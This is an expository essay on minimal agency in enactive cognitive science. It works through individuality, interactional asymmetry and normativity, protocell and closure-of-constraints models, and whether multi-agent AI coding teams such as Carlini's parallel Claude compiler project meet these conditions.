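# Minimal agency in collectives: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity, from insect colonies to multi-agent AI

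## What is minimal agency, and why ask it of groups?

Minimal agency is the least a system must be and do to count as an agent. It doesn't require beliefs, language or consciousness. The idea comes from theoretical biology and enactive cognitive science, a school that treats mind as something living bodies do to deal with their surroundings. The usual example is a bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient. Without a brain or a map, the cell moves toward more sugar on average by altering how often its flagella, the rotating filaments that propel it, change direction. It then uses the sugar to rebuild itself, including its flagella.

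Engineers use the word "agent" for something that looks very different. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) describes how Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had sixteen copies of the company's language model, Claude, write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000, the team produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build the core of the Linux operating system.

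Enactive researchers count the bacterium as an agent but not the programs that wrote Carlini's compiler. People call both agents because each responds to its surroundings, changes them, and can succeed or fail. The enactive distinction depends on what failure does to the system, not on how clever it is. A bacterium that stops finding sugar falls apart. If the compiler had failed to build Linux, Carlini would have been disappointed, but the programs that wrote it would have been unchanged. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, adds that robots and other machines need people to design them and keep them in existence. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) reaches the same conclusion about individual language models, on the grounds that they neither individuate themselves nor have norms of their own.

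### Thin and demanding definitions

Artificial intelligence researchers have mostly used thin definitions of agency. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) collects several of them. Russell and Norvig's textbook counts as an agent anything that "can be viewed as" perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, so a thermostat qualifies. Maes defines an agent as a system that tries to fulfil a set of goals in a complex, changing environment. Franklin and Graesser, after reviewing other definitions, settled on a system that senses and acts over time in pursuit of "its own agenda".

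These definitions work well enough for an engineer, who already knows which object is the robot and what it is for. Barandiaran and colleagues object that words like "sensing", "action" and "goal" need explaining as much as "agent" does. They also ask who does the viewing. A table, a pen, some paper, a computer and a lamp make up a "workplace" because somebody finds it convenient to group them, and no process in the things themselves separates them from the rest of the office. The parts of a clock are more closely connected, but what counts as part of the clock still depends on a person who wants to know the time. If every agent got its boundary from an observer, the observer, also an agent, would need another observer. This would continue without end, so at least some agents must set their own boundaries.

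The regress argument gives a good reason to think that some boundaries do not come from observers, but it does not show that engineers should stop using the thin definition as a tool. Nor will it persuade someone who agrees with the philosopher Daniel Dennett that it is right to ascribe agency wherever doing so yields good predictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* observes that on this view there is no obvious obstacle to calling artificial systems agents. The two sides disagree about what the word "agent" is for. If it is a label that helps people predict behaviour, Carlini's sixteen programs qualify. Enactive researchers want it to pick out a kind of organization, so they look at how a system holds together as well as at what it does.

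Their own definition is therefore more demanding. An agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings, modulate its exchanges with them, and do so by a standard that arises from its own need to persist. This is still less demanding than what most philosophers have meant by agency. The standard conception, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, starts from intentional action, which most of its defenders explain by the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions. A bacterium has none of these, as far as anyone can tell. In *Agency*, Pacherie (2026) argues that starting from intentional action makes it hard to give a positive account of simpler forms of agency. The two approaches can be compatible, since intentional agency may be one sophisticated kind among several.

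### The living cell as the model case

The vocabulary of this tradition is easiest to learn from a single cell. Barandiaran uses a protocell, a simple precursor of the cells alive today. It contains three chemicals, A, B and C, and three reactions that run in a ring: A → B + W, then B → C + M, then C + F → 2A. F is food from outside, W is waste, and M is a molecule that assembles into a membrane around the cell. Each turn of the ring uses up one A and one F and yields two A's, one W and one M, so it converts food into waste, membrane material and more of the reaction network. The membrane keeps the chemicals together so that the reactions can continue.

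The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela named this arrangement autopoiesis, or self-production, in which a network of processes makes the components that keep the network going and set it apart as a unit. Organizational closure, which enactive authors often call "operational closure", is the same form of organization without the chemistry. Every process in the network depends on at least one other process in it and helps to enable at least one other. Researchers have since made this mutual dependence precise in several ways, including closure of constraints and the theory of autocatalytic sets, which are sets of reactions that supply their own catalysts.

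The protocell has closure even though it is open to its environment and constantly needs F. The supply of F does not depend on the protocell, so it is part of the environment rather than the network. These dependencies determine the cell's boundary, so a chemist who drew it elsewhere would be wrong.

The protocell persists only through its own activity, whereas a rock persists by staying as it is. The protocell's membrane molecules decay, and if B yields new ones too slowly, the membrane disintegrates. If the membrane lets food in too slowly, the ring runs down, and if it lets food in too fast, the cell bursts. This condition is called precariousness, meaning that the processes would run down if the network stopped supporting them. In the enactive literature, autonomy means organizational closure under precarious conditions. Engineers use the word in an unrelated sense, for systems that run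 without human intervention. InfoQ (2026) reported that Carlini's agents ran this way, but that does not establish whether they are autonomous in the enactive sense.

The protocell can survive only within a certain range of concentrations, temperatures and food supplies. This range makes up its viability conditions, which provide a first, very thin sense of success and failure. B has to yield membrane molecules at a certain rate, which nobody chose.

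A cell that only produces itself might persist while conditions are favourable and dissolve when they change. Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, argued that a system also needs adaptivity, the capacity to detect drift towards the edge of viability and counteract it before the system fails. Barandiaran and Moreno hold that basic metabolism cannot supply adaptivity by itself, and that a cell needs a regulatory subsystem, such as a bacterium's swimming machinery, that is partly decoupled from the metabolism yet integrated with the whole. Barandiaran and colleagues add that a subsystem that regulates by a fixed norm, whatever the state of the rest of the system, acts as an external constraint even when it is inside the system. This condition matters for any system that contains a controller.

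Adaptivity brings sense-making. Sugar is food for a bacterium because the bacterium's metabolism runs on it, not because of the molecule's structure in itself. A difference in sugar concentration, otherwise only a physical fact, therefore becomes better or worse for the cell. The phrase "swimming up a gradient" describes what the biologist sees. As Barandiaran and colleagues point out, the bacterium has no access to its own movement through space and registers only a series of stronger and weaker intensities over time.

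### From Kant to Di Paolo

The worry about observers recurs throughout the history of the idea. In the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), Immanuel Kant called an organism a "natural purpose", a thing that is both cause and effect of itself, whose parts exist through one another and for one another's sake. An artefact's purpose, by contrast, lies with whoever made it or uses it. In *Life after Kant*, Weber and Varela (2002) regard this as an early account of self-organization that Kant did not fully endorse. He held that people cannot help seeing organisms as purposive, but left open whether organisms really are.

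Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who wrote on the subject from the 1950s, revived the view that organisms have purposes of their own. His evidence was metabolism. A cell keeps its form only by continually replacing its matter, and would be dead if it stopped, so it has to keep acting to stay in existence. Jonas also argued from experience that, because we are alive and know what it is to want to go on living, we recognize the same striving in a bacterium that swims away from a poison.

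This second argument is weak because, as Barandiaran notes, people also mistakenly see striving in animated shapes that seem to chase each other across a screen. Weber and Varela concede that Jonas lacked an empirical theory of self-production, and they find one in autopoiesis, which Maturana and Varela worked out around 1970. At about the same time, the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman was modelling networks of molecules that catalyse one another's formation. In 2000 he defined an agent as a system that can act on its own behalf. Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo and Alvaro Moreno, of the University of the Basque Country, added energy to the account. They define a minimal agent as a chemical system that actively constrains its own boundary conditions to maintain itself, for instance by pumping ions across its membrane against the direction they would drift. Di Paolo introduced adaptivity in 2005, and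 he, Barandiaran and Rohde published their joint definition in 2009.

Talk of purpose is still disputed. *Living systems* criticizes the enactivists who give autopoiesis a central place in their account of mind, including Varela, Evan Thompson and Di Paolo. One can accept that a cell dies without sugar and still doubt that it *ought* to find any. But much of the comparison between cells and AI systems doesn't depend on settling this dispute. It needs only the weaker claim that a cell's own organization, rather than anyone's opinion of it, determines which outcomes keep the cell going and which destroy it.

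### Groups of agents and groups that are agents

Barandiaran and colleagues' 2009 account does not seem to restrict agency to living things. They write that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, and they list patterns of brain activity, loops of sensing and moving, and social habits among the processes that could form a self-sustaining network. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore seems too strict in reading the account as requiring metabolic self-maintenance, and so as denying even minimal agency to artificial systems. Barandiaran and colleagues did think that artificial systems had a long way to go, but they were judging the machines of 2009, so later ones should be examined on their merits.

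If the network can consist of habits, its members can also be whole organisms or programs, so we can ask whether a group has minimal agency just as we ask it of a cell. A practical advantage of this test is that we can examine how a group holds together without deciding whether it can literally have beliefs and desires. Philosophers who start from intentional action have to decide that, and they have argued over it for decades.

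A collective agent is a system composed of agents or agent-like parts that itself meets the conditions for agency. If ten thousand bacteria climb the same gradient, each is an agent, but together they are only an aggregate unless they have some organization of their own. Barandiaran accordingly restricts agency to individuals and "individualized collectives" and withholds it from diffuse causal networks. He mentions governments, along with dogs, as systems to which people correctly attribute agency, but he gives no separate argument for governments.

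A striking joint pattern is not enough for minimal agency either. A tornado's circulation helps to sustain itself and plainly affects the surroundings, but when the weather changes, the tornado vanishes and can do nothing to prevent it.

A multi-agent AI system consists of several AI programs, now usually language models with tools and memory, that exchange messages and act on shared or linked tasks. The tools allow a model's output to run code or edit files. Each session is one run of a model with its own record of the work so far. Ordinary software called the harness starts the sessions and gives them their instructions. Carlini's sixteen agents worked in parallel on a shared store of code. According to InfoQ, he thinks the project's main lessons are about designing the harness more than about the compiler. Other teams divide the labour by role. *Seven Coding Agents. One Chat Window* (Zehentleitner,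 2026) describes software that Zehentleitner built in 78 hours with seven agents in separate sessions, one each for infrastructure, data ingestion, retrieval, the user interface, accounts, a shared library and coordination. He spent 20 to 24 hours on it himself.

The compiler team's sixteen agents used nearly 2,000 sessions, and the team persisted as sessions ended and new ones began, much as a bacterium persists while its molecules are replaced. The resemblance is limited because a bacterium maintains the metabolism that replaces its molecules, whereas the team relied on a harness that Carlini had written, running on computers that other people maintain.

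Any multi-agent AI system therefore raises two questions. The first is whether it maintains its own boundary, through processes that depend on one another and would run down if separated, or whether people hold it together from outside and decide what belongs to it. The second is whether it has goals of its own, set by what it needs to persist, or only goals that a builder, trainer or user gave it. Barandiaran and colleagues treat individuality as a precondition for norms, so on their account a system that doesn't maintain its own boundary couldn't have goals of its own.

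## What do the three conditions require?

Barandiaran and colleagues (2009) describe an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a particular environment, and they expect few people to dispute this. They draw three conditions from the description. There must be a distinct system (individuality), it must do something by itself (interactional asymmetry), and it must do so according to a norm (normativity). They hold that each condition is necessary and that the three together are sufficient. They argue for sufficiency on the modest ground that they find it very difficult to conceive of a system that meets all three conditions and isn't an agent. They also accept that models and experiments may lead them to revise the definition.

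### Individuality

The individuality condition is supported mainly by the regress argument against boundaries that only observers draw. Barandiaran and colleagues find a similar thought in Jonas. He argued that people give an artefact its identity and preserve it through memory and tradition, but can do so only because they already have identities of their own. An organism's identity, by contrast, is "owned by, not loaned to its subject".

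Physical cohesion isn't enough for individuality. Gravity holds a planetary system together, but astronomers decide by convention what counts as part of it. A robot's parts hold together and move as a unit, but they count as a working robot only by a criterion that a designer or observer finds useful.

A system can define its own boundary and still depend on others. Barandiaran and colleagues say in a footnote that an agent may need a community of other agents to evolve and develop. The individuality condition concerns what keeps the system distinct once it exists, so a group founded by other agents could still meet it.

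### Interactional asymmetry

Any individual exchanges matter and energy with its surroundings, and physically the exchange runs both ways. When a bacterium swims, it pushes on the water and the water pushes back, but the water does nothing comparable to swimming. Barandiaran and colleagues consider two explanations for this difference before settling on a third.

One is energy. Kauffman, and Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno, had described agents as systems that gather energy and channel it into work. On this view, a cell acts when it pumps ions across its membrane, but not when osmosis bursts it. A gliding bird is a counterexample, because the wind supplies most of the energy while the bird steers with slight movements of its wings. If acting meant supplying the energy, it would be unclear whether the bird was acting. One could answer that the slight movements cause the bird to reach its target, but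 then "cause" no longer means "supply the energy for".

The other is statistical causation, which an analyst could test by checking whether changes inside the system come before changes in the environment and help to predict them. Such measures typically assume that the statistical properties of the data stay constant and that the interactions are only weakly nonlinear, and many real cases may violate both assumptions. There is also a counterexample, in which one person dives off a cliff into the sea and another falls off it. Gravity, air resistance and wind dominate both movements for nearly the whole descent, and the two differ only for a split second at the edge. The analyst might detect the difference in a large sample of nearly identical dives and falls, but a single dive is already an action. Energy and statistics can still provide evidence of agency in clear cases, though neither defines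 it.

Barandiaran and colleagues therefore use a weaker notion than causation, which they call modulation. They write it with three equations:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)  (1)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)  (2)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is a subset of Q  (3)

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment and t is time, so dS/dt and dE/dt are the rates at which the two states change. The rules F and G determine those rates, and both take S and E as inputs, which makes equations 1 and 2 symmetrical. Q is the set of conditions and constraints under which agent and environment interact, including constraints inside each of them. The agent can alter some of these conditions, and p describes that subset at a given time. Δp is a change in p, H is the rule by which the agent's state causes the change, and T is the interval during which it does so. The asymmetry is in equation 3, because H takes S as its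 input and there is no matching equation in which E alters p.

The example of the diver shows how the equations fit together. Before the jump, the diver's body interacts with solid ground. A sequence of muscle movements (changes in S) then changes the conditions of the interaction (Δp), putting the diver in free fall. The same movements in the middle of a field would have produced a small hop, so the effect depends on the rest of Q. The environment can also change the conditions by accident, for instance if the edge crumbles, whereas an agent changes them systematically and repeatedly, though not all the time. In the extreme case, an agent might only be able to break off an interaction.

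### Normativity

A planet cannot fail to follow its orbit. If astronomers find it somewhere unexpected, they have made a mistake or overlooked something that pulled on it. A bacterium that swims away from sugar and starves does fail, because its organization ends, whereas feeding would have let it continue. The laws of physics and chemistry alone cannot make starving a failure, since the cell obeys them whether it feeds or starves.

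Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, put numbers on this with a very simple model of metabolism. A stands for all the chemicals of the metabolism and F for all its food. Two units of A and one of F make three units of A, the reaction can also run backwards, and A steadily decays into waste. If a and f are the concentrations of A and F, then with the constants that they chose

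da/dt = fa²/2 − 0.075a³ − a.

The three terms stand for growth, the backward reaction and decay. When f is 1.4, the cell has two stable states, one at a = 0, where it is dead, and one at about a = 7.57. If a is below a threshold of about 1.76, the cell declines towards death. Above that threshold, growth outpaces the losses until the cell reaches the higher state. If f stays below about 1.1, the cell eventually dies however much A it starts with.

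If a is 1.5 and f is 1.4, the cell is alive but dying. If it moves to a place where f is 2, the threshold drops to about 1.09, and the cell will recover as long as a is still above that when it arrives. Barandiaran and Egbert use the term "precarious region" for the states in which the cell is dying but could still recover by moving. This is narrower than the usual enactive definition of precariousness, which also covers a thriving cell. Below the precarious region is a terminal region, in which the cell is still alive but food cannot enter quickly enough to save it.

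For each point in the precarious region, they calculate the smallest steady increase in food that would bring the cell back before it dies. They call these values the normative field. Behaviour follows the cell's norms if its effects correlate positively with this field. Failure can therefore come in degrees and be reversible, which a single line between life and death would not allow. The cell's threshold of 1.76 follows from the reactions and the food supply, so nobody had to set it, although the modellers did choose the reactions.

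Barandiaran (2025) describes goal-directedness with an idea from the philosopher Denis Walsh. When starting conditions vary, a fixed mechanism produces a different effect, whereas a system with a fixed goal uses different means to reach it. This is a useful test, but a thermostat passes it by running the heating longer on cold days. The test can show that a system pursues a goal, but not whose goal it is.

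Barandiaran and colleagues allow for psychological and cultural norms as well as norms of biological survival, including ones that originate outside the individual. They require the individual to adopt such a norm, act by it, succeed or fail, and be affected by the result. A system that only optimizes a function fixed from outside does not meet this requirement, and they say researchers should not treat it as a model of agency.

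### The five test cases

Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to five cases.

| Case | Individuality | Interactional asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the flow benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinsonian tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
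| Bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The gas has no identity of its own, because only the container limits it in space. The cell produces and maintains itself, and osmosis may bring its sugar concentration to a healthy level, but the cell's organization does not drive the flow. The kitten's temperature stays within the range in which it can live, but the mother keeps it there. By contrast, the person's own body supplies and drives the tremor, but no norm of that person's governs the movement.

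The "no" in the kitten's row applies to being warmed. The kitten is clearly an agent when it crawls towards its mother. The formal definition allows for this difference because it defines agency for a particular coupling with the environment. A group could therefore also be an agent in one of its interactions with its environment and not in another.

The table's classification of the tremor is less convincing. Barandiaran and colleagues say elsewhere that an agent is not driven to act by internal modules working in isolation from the rest of it. Parkinsonian tremor seems to be driven in just that way. If so, it should fail the asymmetry condition as well as the normativity condition. It is hard to say what it means for a *whole* system to be the source of a movement without mentioning what the movement does for the system. Barandiaran and colleagues seem to agree, since they expect progress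 on asymmetry to come from connecting it with norms.

### The generative definition

The three conditions can be used as a checklist, but a checklist doesn't explain what kind of organization would satisfy it. Barandiaran and colleagues try to explain this with what they call a generative definition. In its short form, an agent is an autonomous organization that adaptively regulates its coupling with its environment according to norms that its own viability conditions establish. In the long form, a system S is an agent for a coupling C with an environment E if and only if clauses 1 and 2 both hold. (S and E now stand for the system and the environment, not for their states.)

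- **Clause 1:** S is an open autonomous system in E.
  - **1.1:** S is a network of interdependent processes. Each depends on at least one other process in the network and enables at least one other, and any of them would tend to run down if isolated from the network.
  - **1.2:** E consists of the processes outside S that can affect S and that S affects.
  - **1.3:** S depends on certain conditions, which S itself specifies and which depend in turn on E.
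- **Clause 2:** S modulates C adaptively.
  - **2.1:** To modulate C is to alter the constraints that determine it, in a way that depends on S.
  - **2.2:** The modulation is adaptive if the change in C helps to maintain some of the processes that constitute S.

Clause 1.1 gives the individuality condition. The terms "depends" and "enables" are deliberately general and cover cases where one process supplies another with matter or energy, limits how it can unfold, or keeps it stable.

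Clause 1.2 is too narrow if taken literally. It would leave the Sun out of a plant's environment, because the plant has no noticeable effect on the Sun. In their commentary, Barandiaran and colleagues say only that the system *might* affect the processes around it, which is more sensible.

Norms come from clauses 1.1 and 1.3 together. The system would fall apart without certain conditions, so changes in those conditions are good or bad for it. Clause 2 provides the asymmetry and ties it to the norms, since an alteration counts only if it helps maintain the system. The alteration doesn't have to help every process, and the system's existence doesn't have to be in immediate danger, so a hungry animal that looks for food well before it is starving still qualifies.

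A footnote to the definition adds that adaptive regulation must emerge from the system as a whole, not from a subsystem in charge of it, "a kind of central controller". Barandiaran and colleagues think this is probably a logical requirement, because the agent has no influence over a subsystem that regulates by a fixed norm.

The argument is good against a controller that is sealed off from the rest of the system, but weaker against a specialized controller that the rest of the system can influence. The paper's own example of a bacterium has a specialized subsystem for sensing and swimming, and it qualifies as an agent because its metabolism modulates that subsystem. So the footnote's ban on central controllers seems too broad, since the argument supports banning only those that are sealed off.

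Even the narrower ban has awkward consequences. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that they don't know what to say about reflexes, which can be adaptive although they operate independently of the rest of the organism. Swimming raises a similar problem. In one version of Barandiaran and Egbert's model, the cell tends to keep going while food is increasing and to turn at random while food is decreasing. If a cell followed that rule whatever its metabolism was doing, its behaviour could match the normative field very well. The footnote would still rule it out, because behaviour can serve a system's norms without being *sensitive* to them.

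### Four processes and their arrows

Clause 1.1 also needs some repair, as a small example shows. In the first case, four processes form a ring, 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 1, where an arrow means "enables". Each process depends on one other and enables one other. If process 2 stops, then 3 runs down, followed by 4 and 1. The clause correctly counts the four processes as one system, since none can continue without the others.

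Suppose the arrows instead formed two separate loops, with 1 and 2 enabling each other and 3 and 4 enabling each other. Each process would still depend on at least one other in the set, enable at least one other, and run down by itself, so clause 1.1, read literally, would be satisfied. But if process 1 stopped, only 2 would run down, and 3 and 4 would continue. The loops could be two cells on different continents. By the same reasoning, any crowd of bacteria would be a single individual, and there would be no difference between an aggregate and a collective agent.

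Barandiaran and colleagues can't have meant this, so "interdependent" must mean connected. When McGann explains their account in *Situated Agency*, he states the stronger requirement that nobody can interact with one part of a closed system without interacting with all the others.

The connection must also run in both directions. Suppose we add an arrow from 2 to 3, and process 3 now needs support from both 2 and 4. If the first loop stops, the second runs down, but if the second stops, the first is unaffected. This one-way dependence, like a parasite's on its host, doesn't make the loops one system, but adding an arrow from 4 back to 1 would. The repaired clause therefore says that one can get from any process in the network to any other by following arrows. It should also pick out the largest set of processes for which this is true, because a big network usually contains smaller loops.

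### Agency without metabolism

The definition allows networks made of habits instead of chemical reactions. Barandiaran and colleagues described this possibility in 2009 as almost unexplored. Egbert (2018) explored it in *Investigations of an Adaptive and Autonomous Sensorimotor Individual* by applying the definition to a simulated robot.

The robot has no metabolism. Its controller, called an iterant deformable sensorimotor medium, keeps a record of how the robot's sensor readings and motor settings have changed together. When the robot returns to a similar combination of readings and settings, the controller uses the record to steer the motors as before. Each repetition strengthens that part of the record, and unused parts fade. A habit in this model is therefore a pattern of sensing and moving that the robot preserves by repeating it and loses if it stops.

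Egbert argues that some of these patterns are autonomous individuals in the sense of clause 1, and that they adapt to changes in the environment in ways that benefit their own viability. He compares this adaptation with two kinds of bacterial swimming, one that depends on the cell's metabolism and one that doesn't. The comparison is relevant to the footnote about controllers because it concerns whether the adaptation responds to how the individual is faring.

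If Egbert is right, agency does not require metabolism. His candidate for agency is the habit, not the robot, whose body would be unharmed if the habit disappeared. This is encouraging for anyone looking for agency in groups, because it means an individual can be a pattern of activity spread across a machine and its surroundings.

The programmer of Egbert's simulation set the rules by which the record fades and strengthens, but did not specify which habits would form. One could still object that the habits are fragile only because the programmer made the record fade. I think this objection is weaker than it looks, to the extent that the rules play the part that physics and chemistry play for a cell, which does not set those laws either. A more serious limitation is that simulating one simple robot shows only that such patterns are possible. Some enactive researchers would reject even that,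 because they hold that a genuine agent must have a living body.

*Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* applies the same idea to people. It describes a person as a mesh of habits that asserts its own identity through action, with goals that go beyond biological needs. People sometimes knowingly act against their own survival, which is a problem for any account based on self-maintenance. This description helps because it allows that a hunger striker, for example, may be maintaining a way of life at the expense of their body.

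### Parameters and variables

Modellers can often choose whether to treat something as a parameter or a variable. This may be the most awkward objection to Barandiaran and colleagues' equations, and they raise it themselves. For example, when a cell alters the permeability of its membrane, one modeller might treat permeability as a parameter, p, which the cell's state changes, and find an asymmetry. Another might include permeability among the variables that make up S, drop equation 3, and get two symmetrical equations for the same cell.

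They answer in part that some constraints can't be treated this way. One is the diver's relation to the cliff edge, because they say it has no description that allows mathematical integration. This may work for the diver, but not obviously for the membrane.

Part of the asymmetry survives a change of labels. Both modellers have to specify what permeability depends on. If it responds directly to the cell's internal state and not to the pond, that is a fact about the cell, however they label permeability. But the pond still affects permeability indirectly, by changing the cell's state. The argument also assumes that the modellers already know where the cell ends. Barandiaran and colleagues concede that they lack a principled account of the asymmetry. They suggest comparing the complexity of the mechanisms that generate behaviour with the complexity of the coupling, but think the link with norms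 will probably be needed too.

Barandiaran's 2025 restatement keeps the three conditions but renames one of them "causal asymmetry". He means a different kind of cause from the one the 2009 paper gave up, and he illustrates it with a sieve. To predict which particles of flour will get through, one needs to know the size of the holes, not the path of each particle. The structure of the sieve is the main cause of the result because it selects among the particles' movements. An agent's organization likewise selects among many small fluctuations, but the organization and the fluctuations belong to the same system.

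He also points out that a whispered word, carrying about a billionth of a joule, can set millions of people moving, whereas pushing them would take at least a billion joules. The difference has to come from how people are organized. This is a reasonable case for calling organization a cause, but it doesn't provide the measure missing from the 2009 paper. It may even make the condition easier to meet, since Barandiaran now grants the tornado a genuine causal asymmetry, though he doesn't count it as a full agent.

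McGann agrees that asymmetry is hard to pin down, and adds that it isn't necessarily zero-sum. An institution and its members might each modulate what happens, at different scales. If so, evidence that a group's members are agents is not evidence against the group being an agent too.

### Is agency ascribed or possessed?

On Dennett's view, to call something an agent is to adopt a useful way of predicting it. McGann partly agrees. Observers' interests and skills influence what they notice, and the person they are watching may have several intentions at once, occupy a social role and be in a setting with its own rules. There will rarely be one complete description of what that person is doing. But McGann denies that this makes agency a matter of convenience, because the structure of the norms in a situation rules out most descriptions, even if more than one may make sense.

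He also doubts that the norms are inside the agent. He uses the philosopher Erik Rietveld's example of a tailor cutting cloth. Whether the cut is good depends on the fabric, the standards of the trade and the fashions of the coming months, none of which is in the tailor's head. McGann concludes that agency belongs to situations, although he grants that the situations must contain agents. The 2009 paper already accommodates some of this, since it allows for norms of social origin. The remaining disagreement is about emphasis in the tailor's case, because the tailor has taken on the norms and suffers if the suit is bad. It would matter more for a system that met a standard but would not suffer from missing it.

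Barandiaran and colleagues say an ideal definition would work almost automatically. A researcher could apply it to a model with unlabeled variables to find the system, its boundary and its norms, and to determine whether the system was an agent, without further interpretation. They admit that their definition can't yet do this. In *Agency at the Interface*, Horibe and Suzuki (2025) also try to separate a system's own organization from an observer's interpretation of it. They look for agency in a loop that arises when a system coarse-grains its own dynamics, reducing many detailed states to a few broader ones.

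Barandiaran gives another reason to think the distinction is real. Some patterns, such as crystals, traffic jams and flocks of birds, follow from general laws once the components and surrounding conditions are in place. He calls this structural emergence. In organizational emergence, different parts contribute in different ways to keeping the whole going, as organs do in an animal. An observer can be wrong about which of these a system shows. He places large thunderstorms somewhere between the two. I find this a persuasive argument that agency isn't *merely* ascribed, though the intermediate cases leave observers some discretion.

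### Are the conditions too strict?

Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023), in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, think that the 2009 definition demands too much because it still relies on notions like perception, action and intentionality, and so is neither minimal nor fully naturalistic. They define an agent as a system that processes information, models its environment, and uses the model in later interactions. Modelling can be as basic as sorting inputs into categories. They accept that even an electron could in principle qualify, if it could categorize its interactions by its position and spin and the result informed what it did next.

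I think the charge about perception and intentionality is mistaken, because clauses 1 and 2 mention only processes, dependence, constraints and maintenance. But Barzegar and colleagues are right that their own account is less demanding, and it may suit their purposes, one of which is to clarify what counts as an observer in quantum mechanics. They are less clear about how the two accounts are related. At one point they suggest that their agents are a subclass of the systems that meet the 2009 definition. That can't be right if their agents include electrons, because an electron isn't a network of processes that would run down without one another.

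The larger disagreement is about whether the boundary between a system and its environment can vary with context. Barzegar and colleagues accept that it can, and they hold that agency depends on perspective. An atom can be an agent if a physicist treats it as a composite of particles, but not if the physicist treats it as a single thing. The regress argument was supposed to rule out this kind of variation for at least some systems.

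They apply the same reasoning to ants, counting each ant as an agent and, in the appropriate context, the anthill too. This makes it relatively easy for a group to qualify as an agent, because the result depends largely on the choice of scale. Under the 2009 definition, a biologist would have to find out whether the colony's processes depend on one another, and whether the colony regulates its interactions with its surroundings in ways that keep those processes going.

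## How can self-maintenance be tested?

The water cycle comes close to meeting clause 1.1 of the agency definition, even in its repaired form. Rain feeds rivers, rivers run to the sea, seawater evaporates into clouds, and clouds bring more rain, so each stage depends on another and enables another. Yet few people would call the water cycle an individual, let alone an agent. "Depends" and "enables" cover too many relations, and anyone examining a colony, a firm or a team of AI programs needs to know which ones count.

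Two formal tests are more specific. Closure of constraints, from theoretical biology, concerns the structures that channel a system's processes. Autocatalytic set theory, from origin-of-life research, concerns the catalysts in a reaction network, and a computer can apply this test automatically.

### Constraints, dependence and closure

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen described an organism as a system that produces all its own "efficient causes", which make a process happen without turning into its product, as an enzyme does when it speeds up a reaction. Kauffman added the role of energy. Hot gas does useful work only if something like a cylinder and piston channels its expansion. Unlike an engine, a cell spends part of its work on rebuilding the structures that made the work possible. Montévil and Mossio (2015) drew on both ideas in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*,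 but they thought Rosen's account was too abstract to apply because it gave biologists little help in recognizing an efficient cause.

They start with a process that turns A into B. A structure C is a constraint on this process at a timescale τ, the characteristic pace of the process, if it meets two conditions at that timescale:

- **Condition I:** C makes a difference to how A becomes B.
- **Condition II:** The aspects of C that make this difference come out of the process unchanged.

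An enzyme meets both conditions, but only at the right timescale. It changes while bound to the molecules it acts on, returns to its original form by the end of the reaction, and decays over much longer periods. Blood vessels are another example. Without them, oxygen would only diffuse. They keep their shape while the blood carries oxygen to the cells, although they grow and change over longer periods.

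Constraints wear out, so something has to repair or replace them. A constraint C1 depends on another constraint C2 if C2, at its own timescale, constrains a process that produces the aspects of C1 that matter for C1's role. For example, ribosomes assemble an enzyme from amino acids in the order that a strand of messenger RNA specifies. The process uses up the amino acids, which are only material, but not the ribosomes or the RNA, so the enzyme depends on both of those constraints.

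The dependence is direct if no later step contributes to the same aspect of C1. After the enzyme is assembled, other proteins help it fold, so its shape depends directly on them and only indirectly on the RNA.

A set of constraints has closure if it meets three conditions:

1. Each constraint depends directly on at least one other in the set.
2. At least one other constraint in the set depends on it, directly or indirectly.
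3. Nobody can split the set into two closed sets.

The definition also sets a boundary between the set and its environment. A constraint belongs to the environment if it supports the set without depending on it, or depends on the set without supporting it.

Condition 3 excludes the two unconnected loops that clause 1.1 allowed. Taken literally, it also wrongly excludes some connected sets, because two pairs of constraints that depend on each other can still be split into two closed sets if each pair meets conditions 1 and 2. Montévil and Mossio avoid this problem by reserving closure for the largest set of mutually dependent constraints in the available description. For example, the heart and lungs depend on each other, but only the whole organism has closure.

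### A heart, the water cycle and a candle

Montévil and Mossio count the heart as a constraint because its architecture comes through each beat nearly unchanged. This architecture includes the heart's geometry, the fibres that contract and the tissue that conducts electrical signals. It channels chemical energy into the movement of blood. The heart might seem not to be a constraint because it gives the blood energy, but that energy comes from chemicals in the muscle cells, which each beat uses up. The blood supplies the tissues that keep the organism going, and the organism in turn maintains the heart. The heart therefore qualifies as a member of a closed set, but it does not form one by itself.

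The stages of the water cycle fail condition II because they don't remain unchanged through the process. Rain, for example, becomes a river. The things that do channel the water, such as the slope of the ground, are not products of the cycle. Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, consider the objection that a river digs its own bed, which then guides the river. They answer that water would still circulate if rivers never altered their beds. This is convincing for the cycle as a whole, but less so for a particular river, whose course may depend a good deal on its earlier flow. Even so, a bed that persisted through its own effect on the water would be a single constraint, and closure requires at least two.

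A candle flame is a harder case. Its heat keeps the temperature high enough for burning, vaporizes wax, and creates a current that brings in oxygen and removes waste. In *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) counted this as organizational closure, meaning a loop between a large-scale pattern and the small-scale reactions that produce it. They denied that the flame's parts have functions, because they all contribute in the same way, by producing one pattern.

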